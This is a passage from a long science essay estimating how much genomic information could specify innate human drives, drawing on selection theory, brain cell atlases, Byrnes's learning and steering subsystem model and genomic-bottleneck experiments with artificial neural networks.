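N ÷ [μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost.

With N at 10,000 and the same mutation rate, this comes to about 10¹² bits, roughly 14,000 times the figure for strong selection. The figure is so much higher because weak selection doesn't have to remove every harmful mutation. Some spread to the whole population and later mutations reverse them, but the better version is still present more than half the time.

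The human genome has a capacity of 6.2 billion bits, so it can't hold 10¹². Hledík and colleagues point out that N/μ is usually far larger than the genome, so the number of letters or some other factor probably sets the limit. Weak selection couldn't fill the genome to capacity either, because each weakly selected letter holds only a small part of its 2 bits.

### What recombination adds

Maintaining this much information with so little selection depends on recombination. The physicist David MacKay calculated that a population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation with recombination, where G is the size of the genome in bits, but at most about 1 bit without it. For the human genome, √G is about 79,000. The square root arises for the same reason as in the simulations that refuted Yudkowsky's limit.

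Watkins calculated how long a message Alice could send. In his model, the genome is a string of 0s and 1s, and the half of the population closest to an ideal string reproduces. With u as the mutation rate, the results were:

- for a genome short enough that selection can keep every letter correct, at most ln 2 ÷ u bits
- for a very long genome with recombination, about 0.11 ÷ u² bits
- for a very long genome without recombination, on the order of (log N) ÷ u bits

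At a rate of one in 100 million, the long genome with recombination could hold about 10¹⁵ bits. Each letter would match the ideal only slightly more than half the time, so no single letter would be reliable. Watkins compares such a genome to an error-correcting code, which spreads a message over many symbols so that it survives errors in some of them.

Humans are far from this case. By Watkins's formulas, it requires a genome much longer than 4 × 10¹⁴ letters and a population above about 25 million, whereas the long-term effective size of the human population is about 10,000. Watkins nevertheless speculated that junk DNA might provide extra capacity, and wrote that "where channel capacity exists, it is likely to be used". Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution would spread information thinly to store more of it, but think that this could happen as a side effect of long genomes and small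 populations.

These calculations also assume that each good letter adds to fitness independently. But genes interact, and recombination can break up a combination of letters that an adaptation depends on. Genes close together on a chromosome also tend to be inherited together, which reduces the benefit of shuffling.

### Eighty-eight bits from a thousand weak preferences

Hledík and colleagues tested the weak-selection formula by simulating a population of 40 individuals. Each individual had 1,000 loci, each with two possible versions, and every good version raised fitness by 1 per cent. Parents reproduced in proportion to their fitness, and each child received a random mixture of two parents' versions. Mutation then flipped each version with a probability of 1 in 2,000.

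Individuals started with about 500 good versions out of 1,000. Selection raised the number until mutation and chance balanced it. At equilibrium the distribution of good versions differed from the neutral one by 88 bits, or 0.088 bits per locus, which corresponds to having the good version at a given locus about 67 per cent of the time. Anyone who looked at one locus alone could easily take it for neutral. But an individual with about 670 good versions is roughly 11 standard deviations above the neutral average of 500, and would almost never arise by chance.

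The selection required was 0.0012 bits per generation. Under the strong-selection formula, keeping 88 loci completely fixed at the same mutation rate would maintain the same amount of information but require about 0.063 bits per generation, roughly 50 times as much.

In other runs, with 10,000 loci, the gains in efficiency stopped when the cost of selection reached about 0.1 bits. From that point, selection at some loci interfered with selection at others, because good versions happened to occur in the same individuals as bad ones. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at any given cost.

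### Why 2 bits per constrained letter is not a bound

Counting 2 bits for every constrained letter can overstate the information in those letters. Dynomight notes that six triplets code for the amino acid leucine but only one codes for tryptophan. If a protein needs leucine at some position, 6 of the 64 possible triplets will work, so the triplet holds log₂(64/6), or about 3.4 bits, instead of 6. A required tryptophan takes the full 6 bits. If another amino acid would work equally well, the triplet holds less.

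Binding sites have even more freedom, because both their sequence and their location can vary. An exact ten-letter site holds 20 bits. If it works equally well at any of 64 positions in a region, about 64 times as many sequences of the region contain a working site, and the information falls to about 14 bits.

The same count can also understate the total, because it includes nothing for the rest of the genome. Hledík and colleagues suggest that DNA without detectable selection could hold a considerable amount of information about traits that depend on very many genes. Some invented densities show how much this could matter:

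- If the 8.2 per cent of letters that Rands and colleagues counted as functional hold 1 bit each, they contribute about 32 MB, half of the 64 MB at 2 bits each.
- If the other 91.8 per cent hold 0.1 bits each, they contribute about 36 MB.

The total of about 67 MB is close to the original 64 MB only by coincidence. Counting 2 bits for each constrained base does not give a safe upper or lower bound on genetic information. The only strict upper bound is still the genome's full capacity of 775 MB.

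Nobody has measured the density in unconstrained DNA, but 0.1 bits per letter is probably an overestimate. In the simulation, Ns was 0.4. By the formula for how often mutations take over a population, a harmful change at such a locus does so 65 per cent as often as a neutral one, and a change back to the good version 145 per cent as often. Overall, the locus changes at about 90 per cent of the neutral rate. This difference would be undetectable at a single letter, but if most of the genome changed a tenth more slowly than neutral DNA, comparisons between species should show a large total shortfall in changes. Published estimates of constraint, roughly 5 to 11 per cent of the genome, already include any such shortfall and leave little room for it. Selection could still go undetected if it also acted on the DNA that researchers use as their neutral standard, because the two shortfalls would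 then cancel out.

### How much information gene regulation needs

Hledík's thesis also approaches the question from the other direction, by examining how much information a genome needs to make each transcription factor bind the right promoters and no others.

Suppose a factor has to bind a tenth of all promoters. This takes the fewest bits on average if a tenth of all possible promoter sequences attract the factor. A promoter that has to bind it then needs log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and one that has to avoid it needs 0.15 bits, for an average of 0.47 bits per promoter. Information theorists apply the same principle when they give common messages short codes and rare messages long ones. Hledík argues that selection pushes regulation toward this arrangement, because a trait that many sequences can produce is easier to evolve and keep.

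For humans, Hledík assumes 20,000 promoters of 2,000 letters each and 1,500 transcription factors, which makes 30 million pairs. At up to 1 bit per pair, the task needs on the order of 30 million bits, or 3.75 MB. At the average of 0.47 bits per pair, it needs about 14 million bits, or 1.8 MB. The promoters contain 40 million letters, so the lower total is about 0.35 bits per letter, far below the capacity of 2 bits per letter.

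The low total depends on chromatin, the packaging that closes off much of the genome. Without it, each factor would have to avoid about 1.6 million stretches of DNA outside promoters separately, and the task would need about 33 million bits. If closed chromatin excludes all the factors at once, marking which stretches are promoters takes only about 155,000 bits. This saves around 19 million bits. Even if each gene that manages the packaging took 10,000 bits to encode, many such genes would together take fewer bits than the packaging saves.

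These figures show what an efficient design would need under invented requirements. Hledík chose the one-tenth share for illustration, and nobody knows which factors have to bind where. The model also leaves out enhancers, which lie outside promoters and must be open to binding in some cells. Real binding is a matter of degree, so a genome needs extra information to keep promoters away from sequences that a factor binds only some of the time. The actual requirement could therefore be well above 1.8 MB.

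### The shortest genome that would still make the same person

D counts only what selection contributed. Dynomight's "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity", the length of the shortest DNA that would still make the same person, also includes features that arose by chance. If people inherited one of two equally useful drives by chance, the shortened genome would still have to specify which one.

Dynomight's guess, corrected to about 15 to 190 MB for one chromosome set, is probably still too high by the essay's own definition. That definition measures the remaining DNA after compression, but the calculation counts a full 2 bits for every remaining letter. Some of that DNA would be redundant. For example, six different triplets all code for leucine.

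It is also unclear how closely the new person would have to match the old one. Dynomight concedes that some approximation is necessary, since removing even useless DNA would make every cell slightly lighter. A reader commented at Asimov Press, which published the essay, that laboratory yeast often lacks the genes for making spores, and that nobody would notice the loss without starving the yeast. Similarly, a person with a shortened genome might seem unchanged for years while lacking a response that appears only in famine or after the birth of a child.

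## How much of the genome could specify innate drives

Estimates based on evolutionary constraint put the functional part of the genome at up to about 85 MB. This has to specify the whole person, so innate drives can take up only part of it. The size of that part is hard to estimate because the genome has no separate section for motivation.

### Why biologists can't sort genes into "brain" and "other"

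Most genes are active in the brain. Ma, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Network-based analysis reveals genetic diversity of human-brain expressed genes*, could compare 18,409 genes between humans and macaques. At least 13,522 of these (73 per cent) are active in the brains of both species, including a gene for the Rh blood group and several immune system genes.

The threshold for counting a gene as active was low, and as with ENCODE's data, activity doesn't prove function. But a higher threshold would not cleanly separate the genes that affect behaviour from the rest, because many of them also do other jobs. For example, the hormone vasopressin influences aggression between males in many animals, and it also controls how much water the kidneys keep. The example comes from *Book review*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes on neuroscientist Gareth Leng's book about the hypothalamus,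 a small region at the base of the brain.

Appetite has the same problem. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) describes the leptin–melanocortin pathway, a chain of signals through which the body's fat stores affect hunger. Mutations that disrupt this pathway cause severe obesity in humans, mice and many other vertebrates, so appetite is one of the clearest cases biologists have of a genetically specified drive. But the pathway also affects height and the timing of puberty. In the study, genes linked to body mass index were unusually active in 291 of the hypothalamus's neuron types, and 426 genes accounted for the pattern.

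Drives also depend on genes that every cell needs. Much of the genome goes towards having a working cell at all, as Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, points out in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). People share a lot of that machinery with yeast. A hunger neuron can't work without it, but it seems wrong to count all of it as information about hunger.

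Conditional complexity is one way to measure how much information innate drives require. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, given some other data. If the given data include everything needed to build a body and ordinary neurons, the drives require only the extra information that makes a hunger neuron respond to an empty stomach, or a baby attend to faces. If nothing is given, the count must also include the information needed to build cells, proteins and a blood supply, and the total approaches that of the whole functional genome. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but their results could differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

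Because gene functions overlap, we can't lower the upper bound on innate drives by subtracting the genes for bones and livers. The bound is therefore the same as for the whole functional genome, and any smaller figure is an estimate. That bound is about 85 MB if the high-end estimate of constraint is right, or 775 MB if it has to be strict.

### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes's estimate starts from the brain instead of the genome. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes argues that it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch and contains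 species-specific circuits that evolution has shaped directly.

He compares these circuits to what programmers call business logic, the parts of a program that handle specific real-world requirements. Tax software, for example, has to attach certain forms for California residents. The equivalent in an animal might be a rule that when it is close to starving, its sex drive falls, its pain tolerance rises, it feels hungry and eating becomes more rewarding.

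According to Byrnes, the Steering Subsystem has several kinds of work:

- It supplies the reward signals that train the rest of the brain. A squirrel and a person may have similar learning algorithms, but burying nuts is rewarding to the squirrel and high social status is rewarding to the person.
- It contains the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness, along with drives such as hunger, disgust, awe and fear of spiders.
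- It probably contains a curiosity drive, and it directs a baby's attention to human faces and speech.
- It triggers some actions by itself. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, such as a diving bird, and makes them run.
- It regulates the body, including temperature, growth, puberty and the release of stress hormones.

Innate rewards need some sensory processing of their own. The superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, processes visual input separately from the visual cortex, because the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent a bird. For the same reason, innate circuits have no direct access to learned concepts such as debt, and how they could influence feelings about debt is a separate question.

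If this division is right, it helps with the estimate, because most of the detail about what people want would be in the small steering part. The genome would still have to specify the learning part's algorithms and general layout. The division is a hypothesis, which Marblestone finds persuasive but also calls "very speculative". Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, adopt it but add the pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, to the steering part. They also note that the genome sets the learning part's adjustable settings. Those settings could affect what people find easy to learn and, indirectly, what they come to value, so a count of the steering part alone may miss some inborn influence on motivation.

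### A few thousand lines of pseudocode

In *Book review*, Byrnes guesses that reasonably comprehensive pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the human hypothalamus would be "maybe a few thousand lines long". He has low confidence in this guess but adds "Certainly not millions", because about 25,000 genes have to build the entire brain and body. The guess covers only the hypothalamus, which takes up about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3 per cent of the brain. The brainstem also has business logic, but Byrnes thinks it is more involved in basic sensory processing and movements such as vomiting.

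To convert the guess into bits, suppose that the hypothalamus needs 3,000 lines of 40 characters each, that the brainstem needs as many again, and that the text compresses to a quarter of its size, as program code often does. Then

6,000 lines × 40 bytes ÷ 4 = 60,000 bytes, or 60 kilobytes.

This is about 480,000 bits, less than a thousandth of 85 MB. A million lines, which Byrnes rules out, would take 10 MB at the same rate. Patel suggested an even smaller program in his interview with Marblestone, a reward function of about a thousand lines of Python. That would be 10 kilobytes by the same method. (He also gave the size of the genome as 3 gigabytes, which is about right only at a full byte per letter.)

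The 60 kilobytes don't include the machinery that the pseudocode depends on. The line "reduce sex drive" takes 16 characters, but it does nothing unless something else defines a sex drive and provides a way to reduce it. In a real program, a library would do this. The genome has to supply the library as well, by making particular neurons grow, carry the right receptors and connect to one another. So the 60 kilobytes are best read as a conditional complexity, the length of the description when a great many parts are already available.

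### Counting the parts

Recent atlases of brain cells give a rough idea of how many cell types the brain has. Researchers measure which genes are active in each of many thousands of cells, then group cells with similar patterns into clusters, which they treat as cell types.

Tadross and colleagues combined data from 433,369 cells of the human hypothalamus and found 452 cell types. Comparing neurons between species, they counted 413 clusters in humans and 320 in mice. They could not match 131 of the human clusters, or 32 per cent, to any mouse cluster. Part of the mismatch arises because the two datasets cover slightly different areas. But among neurons from the middle of the hypothalamus, which both datasets sampled well, 30 of 91 human clusters had no mouse counterpart.

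Byrnes's guess for the hypothalamus works out to roughly seven lines of pseudocode for each of the 413 neuron clusters. That seems low, because his main example, a group of neurons that promotes eating, has a long list of inputs and outputs that he describes as very incomplete. At thirty lines per cluster, the hypothalamus would need about 12,000 lines, or 120 kilobytes after compression.

Mouse atlases provide a rough guide to the brainstem. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) profiled 4.4 million cells from 92 locations and found 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of them neurons. The midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which form the rest of the brainstem. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* compared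 this atlas with another laboratory's, which had 5,322 clusters, and found that the number of clusters per region agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Chen and Macosko think this pattern supports Byrnes's division. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the brain's neurons but repeat a limited set of types, much as a larger artificial neural network repeats the same layers. The hypothalamus and brainstem have fewer neurons but far more types, as one would expect if each circuit handles a different problem. During swallowing, for example, a circuit in the medulla contracts dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates with breathing to keep food out of the airway.

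How many bits could these types take? A person's steering part might have about 3,000 neuron types, a number assumed here from the mouse atlases, and the information about them could include:

- What identifies each type. Langlieb and colleagues could pick out most types by a combination of genes, with a median of three. Choosing three genes from 20,000 takes about 43 bits, so 3,000 types take about 16 kilobytes.
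- Which types connect to which. There are 9 million ordered pairs. At 1 bit per pair, the wiring takes 1.1 MB. If only one pair in 20 connects, it takes 0.29 bits per pair, or about 320 kilobytes.

Both figures are crude. Three genes are enough to recognise a cell type but not to build one. The wiring figure leaves out connection strengths and treats every connection as an independent choice, although similar types probably share many connections. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, by Yao and colleagues (2023), reports that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ less from one another than clusters in the cortex or cerebellum do. If many types are small variations on a common pattern, describing 3,000 of them takes much less than 3,000 times the information needed to describe one.

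A large number of cell types is weak evidence for a large amount of information, because very few instructions can produce many types. If thirty genes switched on or off at random in each cell, they would produce 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. The atlases are better evidence that the amount of information is not tiny, because the types in the steering part occur in particular places and, in the cases researchers have tested, do particular things.

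### Hunger, thirst and other traced drives

The best-studied case is the group of eating-related neurons in Byrnes's example. They are in the arcuate nucleus, at the bottom of the hypothalamus, and release NPY and AgRP, two neuropeptides (short protein fragments that act as signals in the brain). Stimulating these neurons makes an animal eat more. In both humans and mice, the neurons carry a receptor for ghrelin, a hormone that the stomach releases before meals. Nearby neurons release another neuropeptide, α-MSH, which reduces eating. In rats, α-MSH also prompts certain neurons to release oxytocin, which promotes social and sexual behaviour, so a full rat is more inclined to look for company than a hungry one.

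Much of this logic is choosing which signals a neuron sends and which it can receive. Leng counts more than a hundred neuropeptides, and choosing one from a hundred takes under 7 bits. Neuropeptides spread widely and last for minutes, so they can reach every neuron that has the right receptor. Leng argues that the behaviours the hypothalamus governs depend much more on where those receptors are than on the exact map of connections. If so, a drive may need less wiring information than the count of 9 million pairs allows.

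The DNA that implements such a choice takes up more bits than the choice itself. A neuron produces AgRP because transcription factors bind near the AgRP gene in that cell type and not in others. An enhancer may contain several binding sites, each holding up to about 20 bits. The genome also has to encode the neuropeptide and its receptor, though a new drive can often reuse existing ones. Oxytocin and vasopressin differ in only two of their nine amino acids and descend from one ancestral neuropeptide, whose gene duplicated about 400 million years ago.

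Chen and Macosko list rodent experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea, the urge to breathe and what appears to be the experience of social isolation. They also cite case reports of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These reports suggest that the steering part handles more than bodily needs. But stimulating a group of cells can trigger a feeling that depends on much of the rest of the brain, so these reports don't show that a few thousand cells contain everything needed for shame.

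### The difference between humans and chimpanzees

Some human drives differ from those of other apes, and comparing genomes limits how much DNA could be responsible. The two species differ at slightly more than 1 per cent of the letters that researchers can line up between them. About half of the changes happened in the human lineage, or about 0.6 per cent of letters. By the formula that Szewczyk and Rahmann used for compressing one genome against another, differences at that rate cost 0.062 bits per letter. For the 253 million letters that Rands and colleagues counted as functional, the total is

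253 million × 0.062 = 16 million bits, or about 2 MB.

This estimate covers about 1.5 million changed letters. It is probably too high for single-letter changes, because functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest and many of the changes would have had no effect. But it leaves out stretches of DNA that the human lineage gained, lost or duplicated. It also has to account for every inherited difference between the species, including hair, hips and resistance to disease.

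The 2 MB is well below the roughly 21 MB that Hledík and colleagues' limit on the speed of selection allows for the same period, but far above the 35 KB that selection could have written at 1 bit per generation. Marblestone attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees, including their social instincts, to "a tiny number of genes". That could be true of protein-coding genes, but a gene count leaves out most regulatory DNA.

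In *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover*, Schrider and Kern (2015) looked for regulatory changes of this kind. They trained a program to recognise purifying selection from the genetic variation among 1,064 people, and compared its results with conservation across species. DNA that varies little among people but is poorly conserved in other species may have gained a function in the human lineage. Such gains were unusually common near genes for neurotransmitter receptors. This suggests changes in how the human brain uses its chemical signals, which could well include changes in drives. However, the program classified stretches of 10,000 letters at a time, and the sites that matter within each may be a thousandth of that length.

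Two megabytes would not limit human drives as a whole. Hunger, fear, sexual attraction and care for offspring are much older than the split between humans and chimpanzees, so most of the DNA behind them would not appear as a difference between the two genomes.

### From functional megabytes to a range

The table multiplies the genome's 775 MB by the fractions f, c and d. The fraction d counts only the information needed to specify drives, beyond what is needed to build cells and ordinary neurons.

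| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional fraction, f | 5.5% | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| Capacity of functional letters | 43 MB | 64 MB | 83 MB |
| Share of capacity used, c | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Share that bears on drives, d | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Information for innate drives | 0.1 MB | 1.6 MB | 17 MB |

The values of f come from the estimates of constraint. The low value of c is half a bit per letter, slightly more than the 0.35 bits in Hledík's efficient promoters, and the high value is the full 2 bits. The values of d are guesses. For example, d would be 5 per cent if a fifth of the functional information were specific to the nervous system, half of that concerned the steering part, and half of the steering part's share concerned drives rather than tasks such as controlling blood pressure and breathing.

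The high figure is hard to reconcile with the cell atlases. Divided among 3,000 neuron types, 17 MB is about 45,000 bits per type. Recording whether each of 20,000 genes is on or off in a type would take 20,000 bits, less than half as much. Related types share most of that pattern, so the real requirement should be much lower, even allowing for the timing and strength of each gene's activity. The middle figure gives about 4,200 bits per type, which is easier to believe.

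The 60 kilobytes from Byrnes's pseudocode are slightly below the low figure of 0.1 MB. Some gap is expected, because the 60 kilobytes exclude the library functions that the pseudocode calls, and evolution doesn't particularly favor compact encoding. The wiring estimates of 320 kilobytes to 1.1 MB fall between the low and middle figures. A few hundred kilobytes to a few megabytes is therefore a reasonable estimate for innate drives, though the true amount could fall outside this range.

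The weakest assumption is d. Between the low and high columns, f changes by a factor of about two and c by a factor of four, while d changes by a factor of 20, so better estimates of constraint would hardly narrow the range. Marblestone told Patel he didn't know how many megabases of DNA the steering part takes, but he suggests a more direct way to find out. Researchers could identify the genes that distinguish the steering part's cell types and control their wiring, then compare how much of the genome they occupy with the amount for the learning part. Overlapping functions would complicate that count too, but the count would replace a guess with data.

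## How much behaviour a short code can build: the genomic bottleneck

An adult human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. The genome only has to contain rules for growing a brain, not a description of the finished one, and short rules can have elaborate results. A few hundred kilobytes to a few megabytes for innate drives may therefore be less limiting than it seems.

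### A wiring list would not fit

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how long an explicit list of the brain's connections would be. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the list needs

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

This list doesn't include the strength of each connection. The whole genome, at 6.2 billion bits, is about 600,000 times too small to hold the list, and the 85 MB of functional DNA is about 5 million times too small. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. By the same formula, the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, needs a list of about 7 kilobytes, which would easily fit in its 25 MB genome.

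*Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse, which still makes the list about 16,000 times too long for the human genome. This count alone doesn't support the paper's conclusion that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. The bottleneck rules out shared wiring only if that wiring is too irregular for a short set of rules to generate. Zador's simplest example of a wiring rule is that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. This rule takes a few bytes and produces the same grid every time, whether the grid has a hundred neurons or a hundred billion.

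### What animals can do without learning

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours, which leaves little time for learning by trial and error. Better evidence comes from animals raised by another species. Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, describe oldfield mice, which dig long burrows with an emergency exit even when raised by a related species that digs simpler burrows without one. The paper also cites an experiment in which biologists blocked all neural activity in fish during development. Once activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw, although they had had no chance to learn from experience.

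In many cases the genome supplies a framework and experience fills it in. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to which individual. Rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus on their first trip outside the nest, and the contents of the map depend on where they go.

Zador suggests that the bottleneck may also be useful. A genome that can't record details has to rely on general wiring patterns, which are more likely to work in new circumstances. Machine learning researchers call a constraint with this effect a regulariser. He cites a lungfish genome more than 40 times the size of the human genome as evidence that a larger one was possible, but most of the lungfish's DNA may have no function.

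### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea with artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). These networks are programs made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which training adjusts until the network performs its task well. The team used a large network to perform the task and a much smaller one, the "genome", to generate the large network's weights.

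Each unit in the large network had a binary label, which stood for the molecular tags on a neuron's surface. The small network took the labels of two units and calculated the weight of the connection between them. This method was used to recognise handwritten digits.

1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small network to predict the resulting weights from the labels. It has far too few parameters to memorise them, so it can capture only their regularities.
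3. Use the small network to generate a complete new set of weights, and restart the large network from those.
4. Repeat the cycle 500 times, then test a newly generated large network before it has any training of its own.

The other tasks used variations on this method.

| Task | Parameters, large network | Parameters, small network | Compression | Performance before learning | Performance of an ordinary trained network |
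|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 900 | about 3,500-fold | close to trained level | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 6,092 | about 1,200 | 4.9-fold | close to trained level | – |

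Random guessing would score 10 per cent on both the digits and the photographs. When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to 10 per cent, so the skill depended on how the weights were arranged.

The compression ratios are high partly because the large networks had more weights than they needed. As Shuvaev and colleagues note, programmers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss in performance. The absolute size of the code is therefore more informative. At 32 bits per parameter, the 1,973 parameters take up about 8 kilobytes, and the network built from them recognises 94 per cent of handwritten digits. The 8 kilobytes exclude the software that turns labels into weights and runs the network, just as Byrnes's pseudocode excluded the machinery it would call on.

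None of these ratios is close to the 600,000 that the brain would need. In principle the method could reach much higher ratios, because the length of each label grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. A label of 37 binary digits is enough to distinguish 100 billion neurons. But a code that can generate a network of that size won't necessarily generate one that does anything useful.

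Compression helped with new tasks only in some cases. A network generated for handwritten digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than a random one, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits. A network generated for photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started with all the original trained weights, although its code was 92 times smaller than those weights. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect general features of images. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

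HalfCheetah gave the best evidence for Zador's suggestion that the bottleneck is useful. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding on the cheetah's back, that earned about as much reward as running. The compressed networks ran normally. When the team raised gravity by 50 per cent, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than the uncompressed ones, whose odd solutions no longer worked.

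For the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then learned no faster than a random network that had reached the same level. The procedure was also unrealistic, because the small network was trained on weights that the large one had acquired by learning, as if genes could pass on what parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian inheritance, which isn't how evolution normally works.

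### Later experiments

Midler and Vazquez removed the Lamarckian step in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2026). They chose parents by how well the networks performed after learning, but offspring inherited the weights their parents had before learning, with small random changes. After 2,000 generations, newly created networks could balance a pole for about 5 time steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained ones. On a second task, learning facts such as that a canary can fly, 4,000 generations of evolution cut the training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

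This is the reverse of the result with photographs, where networks had a head start but learned no faster. The difference makes sense, because Shuvaev and colleagues' method copied skills that networks already had, while Midler and Vazquez selected for performance after learning. Natural selection can favour both inborn skill and the ability to learn. *eLife*, which published Midler and Vazquez's work, rated the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer objected that offspring still inherit a complete set of weights, so there is no bottleneck, and another thought that earlier researchers had already discovered the method.

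Lachi and colleagues made the model more biologically realistic by assigning neurons to types. Their genome gives the average strength and spread of the connections between each pair of types, and individual connections are set at random within those limits. This worked better than the 2024 method at high compression and worse at low compression. In simulated walking and running, performance declined gradually as the number of types fell, then dropped quickly at around 16 types. Networks from the same genome also differed considerably in how well they walked, so such a genome specifies a range of brains instead of one.

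Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tested how code length grows with task difficulty. Their networks had to track whether the sum of the last several binary digits was odd or even, and gained a copy of the same module for each extra digit. The number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of digits when the team trained the links between modules directly, but hardly grew when a small network generated those links, because almost the same pattern of links worked for every module. Ordinary training still set the other connections, and some of the small networks were slow to start learning.

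Zhou (2026), in *Structure as Computation*, simulated the growth of a circuit of 85 neurons using rules derived from gene activity in mice. The circuit recognised handwritten digits no better than chance at first, but typically reached 89 to 94 per cent accuracy after one pass through the training data. This is weak evidence that the circuit is unusually good at learning, since ordinary networks also learn this task very quickly.

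Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, built a model from the complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain. Without any training of the connections, the model distinguished blue circles from yellow ones 92 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It did much worse on shapes, reaching only 64 per cent even after training, while networks with randomly rewired connections reached 70 per cent. Those networks used far more wiring, though, and the fly's wiring did better than random versions with similar connection lengths. The map comes from an adult fly, so experience may have shaped some of the connections.

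### Development and environment as a decoder

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, propose that the genome is a compressed model of the organism, which evolution encodes and development decodes. A compressed code needs a decoder to unpack it, and the code can be very short if the decoder is good.

Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, provide data that show how short. Their simulated genome has 54 parameters, which control how chemicals spread, when cells divide and where nerve fibres grow. From a single cell it can grow a small network to balance a pole. The team generated 50,000 genomes at random, and 95 per cent of the resulting networks were poor at the task. But 769 were perfect or nearly so. By the rule used for yeast promoters, choosing a genome from that group takes

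−log₂ (769 ÷ 50,000) = 6 bits.

Six bits can't describe how to balance a pole, but they are enough here because the rules of development already favour the right kind of network and the task is easy. In a living animal, the genome also encodes much of the decoder, including the proteins that guide growing nerve fibres, so that information has to count towards the organism's total.

The environment can also help decode the genome. In 2026, writers on AI alignment debated a proposal that evolution works like a programmer using a very high-level language, in which one short command can call on a huge library of existing code. The library includes everything a developing animal can count on finding around it.

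For example, suppose parents reliably show their children pictures of bears. A genome that makes children pay attention to what their parents show them will then give almost every child the concept of a bear. A full description of that concept might be thousands of times longer than the genetic instruction. The proposal also allowed for instructions that act on a brain that has already learned, such as copying a circuit from one region to another or combining halves of two circuits. This is speculation, but such instructions would let a few bits build on much learned structure.

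One objection was that people would normally call the bear example learning. The reply was that it is also compressed encoding, because a child in that environment could hardly have learned anything else. Both descriptions fit, but they differ on what the genome controls. The details about bears come from the pictures, so if the parents showed pictures of wolves instead, the same genome would produce the concept of a wolf.

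Another critic compared a newborn brain to an untrained language model, which is useless until it has processed a large amount of text. The comparison is reasonable for most of what adults know, but the fish and the burrowing mice show that some complex behaviour doesn't have to be taught. Fear of snakes and spiders may be partly innate and partly learned. The genome seems to prepare people to recognise these animals and to learn quickly from others, sometimes from a single frightened adult, which kinds to fear.

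### What *n* bits can choose

Computer science has an extreme example of how much a short code can produce. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that follows a table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries with 24 possible values each, so the machine takes 10 × log₂ 24, or about 46 bits, to specify. One of these machines, started on a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 ones, with 8,191 zeros among them. A small genome therefore does not prove that innate behaviour has to be simple.

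But 46 bits can distinguish at most 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, machines. There are 2¹²²⁸⁹ patterns of ones and zeros as long as that machine's output, and five-state machines can produce almost none of them. For any code, if the decoder and environment are fixed, *n* bits can select among at most 2ⁿ outcomes, however elaborate each one is.

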